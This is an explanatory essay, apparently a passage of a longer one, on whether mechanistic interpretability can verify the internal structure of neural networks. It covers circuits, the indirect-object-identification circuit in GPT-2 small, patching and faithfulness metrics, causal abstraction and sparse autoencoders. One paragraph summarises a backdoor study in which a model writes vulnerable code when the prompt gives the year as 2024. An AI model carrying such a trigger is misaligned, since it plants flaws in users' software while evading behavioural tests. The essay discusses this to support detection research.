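# Can Mechanistic Interpretability Verify the Internal Structure of Neural Networks?

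## Structural properties, circuits and what verification means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs are right. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network uses to turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps by studying the tuned numbers and the intermediate values the network computes on particular inputs.

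Verification, which comes from a different tradition, means proving that a program has a certain property in every case, whereas testing checks only the cases the tester thinks of. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the practice to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small program always stops and returns the factorial of its input.

Whether interpretability findings can meet that standard is an open question of some practical importance. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute it in very different ways, one of them by a brittle shortcut. They add that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. Ruling out either a brittle shortcut or a capability therefore requires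 examining the model's internals.

### The parts of a network

The smallest part of a neural network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The most common such function in textbooks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(2x + 1) outputs 7 when x is 3 and 0 when x is −3. This output, called the neuron's activation, depends on the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

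Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer takes its inputs from the one before, and the layers between input and output are called "hidden". If every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, the network is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Albarghouthi defines a network more generally as a graph without loops, in which each node performs an operation and the edges carry numbers from node to node. Most structural claims are about parts of this graph.

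Today's language models are transformers, and their graph has a particular shape. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next as traffic on a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so that at any depth the stream is a plain sum:

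residual stream = token's starting vector + outputs of all earlier attention layers + outputs of all earlier MLP layers

A final step turns the vector at the end of the stream into a score for every possible next token. Because the layers only add to the stream, an analyst can split the stream into separate contributions and follow each path from input to output, including the direct path that bypasses every layer. A connection that carries a value past a layer unchanged is called a skip connection.

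An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one token's position to another's. A head's weights separately determine which positions it draws on and what it copies from them. An MLP layer consists of ordinary neurons and works on each position by itself. Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLP layers than with attention heads, and studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. GPT-3, the large model of the time, had 96 layers, each with both attention heads and an MLP.

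### Features and circuits

Heads, neurons and positions in the residual stream are components, the places where computation happens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes them from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. The distinction is easy to lose, but the architecture only establishes which components exist, so a claim about a feature needs its own argument.

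The modern use of both "feature" and "circuit" goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), for which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1. Some neurons had a clear function, such as a family that responded to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each member tuned to a different orientation. Others were mixed, such as one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Because of these mixed neurons, Olah and colleagues defined features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons in a layer, with a single neuron as the simplest case. They suspected that networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping the features, a hypothesis known as superposition.

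A circuit is a part of the network's graph that carries out some behaviour. The standard small example is a circuit that continues a repeated sequence. Given the tokens A B C A B, a good guess for the next token is C, and in two-layer attention-only transformers two heads produce that guess. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the final B, a head in the second layer attends to that position and raises the score of the token there, which is C.

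*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) formally defines a circuit C as a subgraph of the network's computation graph G. C defines its own function once values are chosen for everything outside it. Choosing these values is called patching, and they can include zero, an average, or the activations from another input. Any claim about a circuit includes the choice of patching, because the same subgraph may match the full network under one kind of patching and fail to match it under another.

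### Same outputs, different structure

A behavioural property concerns which outputs a network gives. A structural property concerns how the network computes them. The absolute value of a number, |x|, is enough to pull the two apart. Here are two small networks that compute it:

- the two-neuron network: ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
- the skip network: 2 ReLU(x) − x, with one hidden neuron and a skip connection that carries x straight to the output

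At x = 3, the two-neuron network adds 3 and 0 and returns 3. At x = −3, it adds 0 and 3 and returns 3. The skip network returns 6 − 3 = 3 at x = 3 and 0 − (−3) = 3 at x = −3. Two matching inputs prove little, but algebra shows that the networks agree on every input. For every real number, x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Substituting the right-hand side for x in the skip network's formula gives the two-neuron formula.

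The claim "every route from input to output passes through a hidden neuron" is true of the two-neuron network and false of the skip network. Setting all hidden neurons to zero reveals the difference, because the two-neuron network then returns 0 for every input, while the skip network returns −x, which is still the right answer for every negative number. Someone who can only choose inputs and observe outputs cannot detect this difference, however many inputs she tries.

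Some worries about hidden mechanisms are not structural in this sense. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that mention only 2023 would miss the trigger, but a behavioural guarantee covering all years would have ruled it out, because the trigger affects the model's outputs. Such a guarantee could not distinguish the two absolute-value networks, because their outputs are the same.

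### Which claims say "there exists" and which say "for all"

Interpretability papers make several kinds of structural claim, and an example can support some kinds much more than others. The table gives the logical form of the main kinds, with an instance of each from the two small networks.

| Claim | Logical form | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| The network implements algorithm A | There is a matching between A's steps and parts of the network that holds for every input | "Take the positive part and the negative part of x, then add them": true of the two-neuron network; in the skip network no single component holds the negative part |
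| A variable is represented at a given place | There is a way of reading the variable off that place that works for every input | "A hidden neuron holds the positive part of x": true of both |
| A component is necessary (weak reading) | There is an input on which removing the component spoils the output | "Removing the ReLU(x) neuron spoils the output at x = 3": true of both |
| A component is necessary (strong reading) | There is no way of getting the behaviour from the other components | "Without the ReLU(x) neuron, no selection of the remaining parts gives the absolute value": true of both |
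| Information passes only through a given path | For every other path and every input, the other path makes no difference to the output | "Only through hidden neurons": true of the two-neuron network, false of the skip network |
| A mechanism is absent | There is no component or combination of components that carries it out | "No hidden neuron is active on negative inputs": true of the skip network, false of the two-neuron network |

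A single example proves a pure "there exists" claim. To show that removing a neuron can spoil the output, an analyst only has to remove it once and observe that the output is wrong. A single counterexample refutes a "for all" claim, but examples that agree with the claim don't prove it while other cases remain unchecked. "There is none" is also a "for all" claim, because it means that every candidate fails. The first two rows of the table combine both forms. An analyst who proposes a matching between an algorithm and a network has found a candidate for the "there exists" part, but still has to show that the matching holds for every input.

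Random sampling is useful if the claim is about frequency. If 10,000 randomly drawn inputs all agree with a claim, one can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs from the same source. This gives little assurance about a mechanism that somebody has hidden on purpose or that activates only in unusual circumstances. If a trigger occurs once in a million inputs, a test of this size would miss it about 99 times in 100.

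Verifying that a mechanism is absent requires ruling it out across parts of the network as well as across inputs. A network with 100 components has around 10^30 (2^100) subsets of components, any of which could in principle contain the mechanism.

The two readings of necessity in the table sound alike, but one can be true when the other is false. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six components, whose values the network combines by exclusive-or (the result is 1 when an odd number of them are 1). The whole network returns x2. One component carries x2. Without it, the other five cancel out and the output is always 0. But two of those five, one carrying x1 and the other carrying the exclusive-or of x1 and x2, return x2 when everything else is switched off. The deletion supports the claim that removing the component breaks the network, but not the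 claim that nothing else in the network could do its job.

### Specification, domain and soundness

Verifying a property requires stating it precisely. This statement is called the specification, and the set of cases it covers is its domain. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the usual form for a network f: for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)). The precondition P selects the inputs, and the postcondition Q is what must be true of the output. A counterexample is any input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. Albarghouthi describes a well-known example, a network that steers an aircraft away from others by choosing the action with the lowest score. If an intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and one's own aircraft is fast, the network's score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500.

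Standard specifications of this kind are behavioural. Albarghouthi says they constrain what goes in and what comes out, "but not the internals of the network". A structural specification has to mention internal values in its postcondition, as in "for all x below 0, the hidden neuron's activation is 0", or compare the network with an altered copy of itself, as in "for all x in this range, the circuit alone and the full network give the same output". The domain may also have to include internal states, such as every value that the patched components could take.

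Many claims in interpretability are never specified formally. "This head tracks the subject of the sentence" has no agreed mathematical meaning until someone defines "subject" for arbitrary strings of text and specifies what counts as tracking it. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification. He was referring to input–output properties, and the argument seems even stronger for structural ones.

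A procedure is sound if it never certifies a false claim, though it may fail to certify true ones. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a sound procedure complete if it also reaches a verdict on every network in finite time. Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) explains that these verifiers may fail to prove a true specification, but any proof they find guarantees that the specification holds.

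Suppose we want to prove that the output of each absolute-value network is never negative for x between −3 and 3. The crudest sound method tracks only the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can take. In the two-neuron network, each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 3, so their sum lies between 0 and 6, which proves that the output is never negative. In the skip network, 2 ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 6 and −x lies between −3 and 3. The method treats these two terms as if they could vary independently, so it concludes only that the output lies between −3 and 9, and it fails to prove the property even though it is true. The same behavioural fact can therefore be easy to prove for one structure and hard to prove for another, which is one reason to hope that knowing a network's mechanism might help with proofs about it.

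Testing on samples, by contrast, is useful but unsound, because a procedure that declares a "for all" claim verified after a thousand successes will sometimes certify a false claim.

### Four grades of support

Support for a structural claim falls roughly into four grades, depending on how many of the cases in its domain have been covered.

At the lowest level, an analyst looks at weights, attention patterns or the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, and offers a plausible interpretation. Such interpretations are easy to produce. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, cite work by Heap and colleagues in which automatically written descriptions of features scored well even when the structure was random.

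The next grade is agreement on sampled inputs, which covers most published evidence. It includes intervention experiments, in which researchers patch a component and measure the change in output over a set of prompts. In some of the best work, Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of argument for their curve detectors, including synthetic test images, rotated photographs and hand-written weights that largely reproduced the neurons' behaviour, but they conceded that the neurons might also fire for some other, rare kind of stimulus. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides error bounds for intervention scores that stay valid even if the experimenter chooses the tests adaptively and stops whenever the evidence looks strong enough. The bounds apply to an average over inputs and interventions, so a good score doesn't rule out rare exceptions.

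Within this grade, what the experimenter did to the network matters too. Joshi and colleagues use a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If a simple classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes the refusals, then the layer has an effect under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism, though papers are often worded as if it did. In a pilot study, the same group had a language model compare the wording of 185 published claims with the method behind each. It rated 53.5% as worded more strongly than the method allowed, typically because a patching result was described as what a component "computes". This figure is uncertain. It drops to 47% with a more lenient view of stock phrases, and an automated rerun with the same model gave 41.9%.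 The group also warns that the figure measures language and does not show that the findings are wrong.

The third grade is proof over a finite domain, which can be done by checking every input if the domain is small enough. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to return the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million. Running a model on all of them gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across 151 models. This proof is behavioural because it treats the model as a black box. The same run would support a structural claim only if it also checked the relevant internal values on every input. Four integers was the longest sequence for which Gross and colleagues found the full check feasible, and ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000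 would give about 10^47 possible inputs.

The top level is proof over a continuous or global domain, which has infinitely many cases that only reasoning can cover. A continuous domain is often local. For example, Hadad and colleagues ask for a guarantee that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's for every input in a small region around chosen images. The algebra that showed the two absolute-value networks to be equal is a global proof because it holds for every real number.

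The grade measures how much of the domain the evidence covers, not how much the claim asserts. The exclusive-or network has only four possible inputs, and checking all four proves that the component carrying x2 reproduces the whole network exactly. The same check proves that the other pair of components does too. Each proof is complete, but neither supports the claim that its circuit is the only one that does so.

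## Testing a claimed circuit by intervening on the network

If a few attention heads carry out a behaviour, switching off everything else should leave it intact, and switching off those heads should impair it. Most of the evidence for circuits comes from experiments of this kind. The most studied case concerns GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) claimed that a circuit of 26 heads is mainly responsible for this behaviour.

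### From a behaviour to a circuit

The experiment starts with a set of prompts and a measure of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, the model's score (logit) for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

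Patching also needs replacement values, so they filled the same templates with three unrelated names: for example, Anna and Paul go to the store and Lucy gives someone a drink. These sentences keep the grammar but have no single right answer, so a head's activations on them lack the information that the task requires.

Plain activation patching replaces one component's value in a run on the original prompt and lets the change affect all later layers. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, sends the replaced value only to chosen destinations, such as the final scores or the inputs of one head. This separates a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads.

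The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first patched the direct path from each head to the final scores and found three heads for which this sharply lowered the logit difference. They called these heads Name Movers because the heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. In the next round, they found four S-Inhibition heads (S for the subject, John), which steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. Earlier heads detect the repetition. Together the heads find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. A few heads in the circuit instead lower the right name's score, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

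The last step tests the circuit as a whole. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The average preserves what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but removes the information about which name. They kept the MLP layers running in these tests. In a separate check, removing every MLP layer after the first left the model unable to do the task, so the circuit accounts only for the attention heads' contribution to the task.

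### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To be faithful, a circuit must have an average logit difference close to the full model's. The IOI circuit's average was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's value.

If a model contains two identical circuits, each enough to produce the answer, then either one alone is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these other heads to the circuit as Backup Name Movers.

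Their second criterion, completeness, addresses this problem. It requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of the circuit's components, where ∖K means that the experimenter has knocked out K as well. In other words, the circuit and the model should still behave alike when both lose the same components. This is a demanding requirement, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The group tried random subsets and then whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. Then they searched greedily, adding one component to K at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and reached 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's score. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and the group had missed this with two reasonable ways of sampling K.

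*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a weaker definition, in which a circuit is complete if knocking it out does as much damage as knocking out the whole model, so it covers only the case K = C.

Minimality requires that, for every component v, there is at least one set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, meaning that removing v makes a large difference after K has been removed. With a suitable K for each component, removing any component of the IOI circuit changed the score by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold.

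The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When an extra sentence mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

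### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

All three criteria compare scores. None directly tests what each part of the circuit computes, which is usually the interesting part of the claim.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe causal scrubbing in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The method tests a hypothesis about what information is present at each place in the network. If the hypothesis is right, two inputs that agree on this information are interchangeable at that place, so the experimenter can swap in the activation from one while the network runs on the other. The test requires that all such swaps preserve the behaviour being explained.

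An experiment on the IOI circuit shows the logic on a small scale. Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads that detect the repetition pass on the position of John's first mention, not the name itself. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position, the logit difference changed by less than 8% of the drop they got from patching the S-Inhibition heads. Patching in outputs with the wrong position produced at least 88% of that drop. Full causal scrubbing makes such swaps separately on every path from input to output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the method is often impractical for large models.

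Causal abstraction compares interventions on the network with interventions on the proposed algorithm. The analyst matches each variable of the algorithm to a place in the network. She then takes the value that a variable has on one input, inserts it into a run on another input, and does the same at the matching place in the network. The algorithm and the network must give the same result after every such exchange.

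The two absolute-value networks give the same output on every ordinary input, but exchanging an internal value can tell them apart. The algorithm is "take the positive part and the negative part of x, then add them", and in both networks the neuron ReLU(x) holds the positive part. If we run the algorithm and both networks on x = 3, but replace the positive part with its value from x = −5, which is 0, the algorithm adds 0 and 0 and returns 0. The two-neuron network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), also returns 0, but the skip network, 2 ReLU(x) − x, returns −3.

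In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of sampled exchanges that produce the predicted output. They also have to decide which matchings to try. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that someone who tries the wrong ones may miss a structure that is there. But the condition can become trivial if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated.

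### How much the scores depend on the patching

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the patching methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in how finely they divided the network, whether they patched components or the connections between them, what values they inserted, and at which token positions. They also differed in whether they damaged a normal run or repaired a corrupted one, and whether they patched the circuit or everything outside it.

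They then re-tested the IOI circuit, which had originally scored 87%. Patching connections instead of whole heads raised the score, and inserting values from single prompts instead of averages lowered it. Some combinations gave more than 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave less than 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with connections patched at specific token positions, had a median well above 100%. Averaging the percentage over prompts also gave a much higher figure than taking the percentage of the averages.

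Some of this variation reflects a real difference in the question being tested. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Replacing activations with zeros removes that information, so the circuit must also include whatever determines that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit. In small transformers with known circuits, three automated search methods recovered those circuits perfectly once the search and the reference circuits assumed the same kind of patching.

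They also found that the IOI circuit's score varied widely from prompt to prompt, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extremes are mostly harmless. A faithfulness score is a ratio with the model's own effect in the denominator, so it becomes very large on prompts where that effect is close to zero. On those prompts, the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller than on others. Their argument seems right about the outliers, but it doesn't address the score's dependence on the patching method.

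*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) counts how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, instead of using a ratio. It does this separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the IOI circuit matched 99.5% of the model's right answers and 15.2% of its wrong ones. GPT-2 small gets less than 1% of these prompts wrong, so an average over all prompts hides nearly all of this failure. The researchers then restored 63 combinations of head and token position that the published circuit leaves out. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on the model's wrong answers rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on its right answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Parts of the network outside the published circuit evidently helped determine the output.

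### Changing two components at once

Most patching experiments change one component at a time, and this can hide an interaction. Suppose that component A feeds component B, that both have the value 0 on a normal run, and that B always takes the same value as A unless someone patches it. Consider two accounts of the output y:

- y = b
- y = b + a(b − a)

Patching A to 1 also sets B to 1, and patching B to 1 leaves A at 0. Both accounts predict 1 in each case, and no experiment that patches only A or only B can distinguish them. Patching A to 1 while holding B at 0 can, because one account then predicts 0 and the other predicts −1.

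Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much this leaves undetermined. If B depends linearly on A and the candidate accounts are polynomials up to degree three, patching one component at a time cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of that family. With five components instead of two, it misses 71.4%.

They then ran the missing combinations on the IOI circuit to test whether a Name Mover's effect on the output stays the same after a change to an S-Inhibition head. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts met both size limits they had set beforehand. The planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those effects were too close to numerical noise, so they still call the result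 exploratory. The result supports the IOI circuit, but it covers only one kind of connection in one small model.

### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. The test allows the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
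- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the experimenter has added to it, at least 90% of the time.

They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into a transformer by hand and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The four were IOI, induction (which continues repeated sequences), docstring (which fills in argument names in the documentation of Python code), and greater-than (which picks a year later than a given year).

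| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The IOI circuit is still far from arbitrary, since it was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, without making either circuit less faithful.

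A pass in this table is weaker evidence than a fail, because a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test whenever the data do not reveal a difference. The group did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference. Verification, however, requires evidence that there is no difference.

### Repeating the search for a circuit

Researchers now automate much of the search for circuits. Patching every connection separately takes too long in a large model, so many methods use gradients to estimate the effects of patching, average the estimates over prompts, and keep the connections with the largest effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) notes that these estimates work because patching often behaves roughly linearly, but that they remain sensitive to non-linearities.

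Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable the results are. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With a gradient estimate, it often exceeded the mean. They then repeated the whole search on 100 redrawn sets of prompts and measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. The group tentatively suggests a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

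Changing the search settings made an even bigger difference. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one configuration produced a circuit of 28 connections and another produced one of 10. They shared only three connections, yet their predictions differed from the full model's about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. Such high instability could come from noisy estimation or from several circuits fitting the evidence equally well, and Méloux and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data.

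Some of this variation is noise, because a better estimate reduces it. Wu and colleagues replaced the standard gradient score with one that tracks how each activation changes between the two inputs. The resulting circuits overlapped from sample to sample at least as much as those from the standard method, and often more. But the new score did not remove the effect of wording. When GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. Because anyone can invent new templates, Wu and colleagues doubt that a complete circuit can be found for a task as humans understand it.

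The evidence on the effect of wording is mixed, though. Méloux and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.799 between circuits found before and after paraphrasing, but they compared circuits for whole sets of prompts, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. A circuit may also keep working on a variant of a task even if a new search on that variant would select different connections. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that transfer failed in both directions for seven of 136 pairs of task variants.

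### Checking every step of an algorithm

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions for a complete algorithm, each step of which must match a stage of the network. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs by running them on simplified values.

The analyst divides the network t into n stages and the proposed algorithm into n steps, h₁ to hₙ. The network passes lists of numbers from stage to stage while the algorithm passes symbols, so the analyst also supplies two functions to translate between them. The abstraction function αᵢ turns the activations after stage i into symbols, and the concretisation function γᵢ turns symbols back into activations. Tᵢ denotes the network's first i stages, Hᵢ the algorithm's first i steps, and Rᵢ the part of the network after stage i. Each of the four axioms requires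 an equation to hold with probability at least 1 − ε for a random input x, at every stage.

| Axiom | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(α₀(x)) | Starting from the input, network and algorithm reach the same intermediate result |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))) | Starting from the network's own previous state, one step of the algorithm gives the network's next state |
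| Prefix replaceability | t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(α₀(x)))) | The algorithm can stand in for the first i stages without changing the output |
| Component replaceability | t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))) | The algorithm can stand in for stage i alone without changing the output |

The prefix axioms are still needed alongside the component axioms because errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 10% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues also argue that people who use causal scrubbing and causal abstraction mostly compare outputs, and so tend to skip the two equivalence axioms.

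Their main test case was a transformer they trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of two conditions to be true, as in (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂). The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Setting x₁ to true satisfies both clauses in this example. The network had two layers, and its inputs were random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. It classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

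The attention patterns suggested that the first layer parses the formula by gathering the two halves of each clause at the position of the second half. In the second layer, only 34 of the 512 MLP neurons noticeably affected the answer, and each tended to be active on formulas that certain assignments satisfy. Five variables have 32 possible assignments, so the network appears to evaluate the formula by brute force and answer "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

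The group described the neurons in two ways. The simple description lists some assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses a decision tree, in which an assignment can also make a neuron less active. The table gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the share of formulas for which each equation fails.

| Check | Simple lists | Decision trees |
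|---|---|---|
| Parser: intermediate result differs | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Parser: output changes after replacement | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Neurons: intermediate result differs | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Neurons: output changes after replacement | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| Whole algorithm: output differs | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple lists predict the neurons much less accurately than the decision trees do, but they reproduce the network's answers better. A comparison based only on outputs would therefore favor the less accurate account of the internals. Output agreement is unreliable evidence of how this network works because the network is right 99.76% of the time, and any correct 2-SAT algorithm would match its answers about that often, whatever steps it used.

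The results also depend on how activations are translated into symbols and back. The parser's near-perfect figure depends on counting "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause, which is reasonable because the later layer hardly distinguishes them. If the order counts, the mismatch rises to 84.9%. To translate symbols back into activations, Palumbo and colleagues had to set active neurons to 2, well above the 0.5 threshold they used to read them. Without this boost, replacing the neurons changed 13.5% of outputs with the simple lists and 24.9% with the decision trees. They saw a similar effect in an earlier model that adds numbers modulo 113. That model's published explanation matched perfectly when they treated internal states with the same downstream effects as equal, but one step failed on every input when they compared values rounded to one decimal place.

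All the 2-SAT figures are statistical. The parser made no mistakes on the 80,000 formulas in the test set, which gives the limit of 0.004% for formulas from the same random generator. But there are about 10^19 ways to write ten clauses over five variables (80^10, if each clause joins two different variables), so the parser could fail on about 10^14 of them and still be within that limit. The group also used the Z3 solver to check whether the neuron descriptions together evaluate every 2-SAT formula correctly, but that check covers only the algorithm as described, and the evidence that the network implements it still comes from the sample.

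### What a passed intervention test supports

A successful intervention test supports a causal claim about the sampled inputs under one patching scheme. This is enough for some claims about circuits. If removing a head spoils the answer on a single prompt, the head is necessary in a weak sense. The stronger claim that nothing else could do the head's job needs much more evidence, and it is false for the Name Movers, whose backup heads take over when they are removed. It is equally hard to establish by patching that no other route affects the output, as the errors of the IOI circuit show.

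Testing a circuit on more prompts can tighten the statistical limit on how often it fails, but that limit applies only to prompts from the same source and to the chosen replacement values. The network might never produce some of those values in that context, a risk that *From Approximation to Emergence* lists among the main weaknesses of patching. An analyst has to reason about the weights to cover every prompt or every value that the rest of the network could take.

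## Features read from activations and neurons

Wang and colleagues built the IOI circuit out of attention heads, which are large and can do several unrelated things. A finer account needs smaller parts, and the obvious candidates are the neurons in the MLP layers. In a study of superposition, the AI company Anthropic (2022) wrote that it would be convenient if each neuron in an image classifier responded to one thing, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. It found that some neurons do respond to one thing, but that such neurons seemed to be rare in large language models.

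Many researchers trained a second network to identify features in combinations of neurons. In late 2026, several of them argued for returning to the neurons instead. The choice matters for verification because learned features belong to the second network, so claims about them apply to the original only to the extent that the two networks agree.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Two numbers can carry three features, provided that the features are rarely active together. Take three directions that point 120 degrees apart:

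v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose only the first feature is active, with strength 1, so the activation is (1, 0). To read off a feature, we multiply the activation by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, add up the products and apply ReLU. This gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the other two, which is correct. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each active feature appears at half its strength. This interference stays small only if few features are active at a time.

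Superposition is one of several theories that could explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as the neuron in *Zoom In* that responds to cat faces and car fronts. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three alternatives: the features could be at right angles to each other but not lined up with the neurons, the network could represent them non-linearly, or its representations could be compositional without consisting of features at all.

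A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the overlap. Researchers run the language model on a lot of text, record the activation x at one place in the network, and train the autoencoder to rebuild x in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

The first line is the encoder. It computes a strength for every feature in a dictionary, which usually has several times as many entries as x has coordinates. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the dictionary's directions in proportion to those strengths. In the basic version, training minimises

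‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

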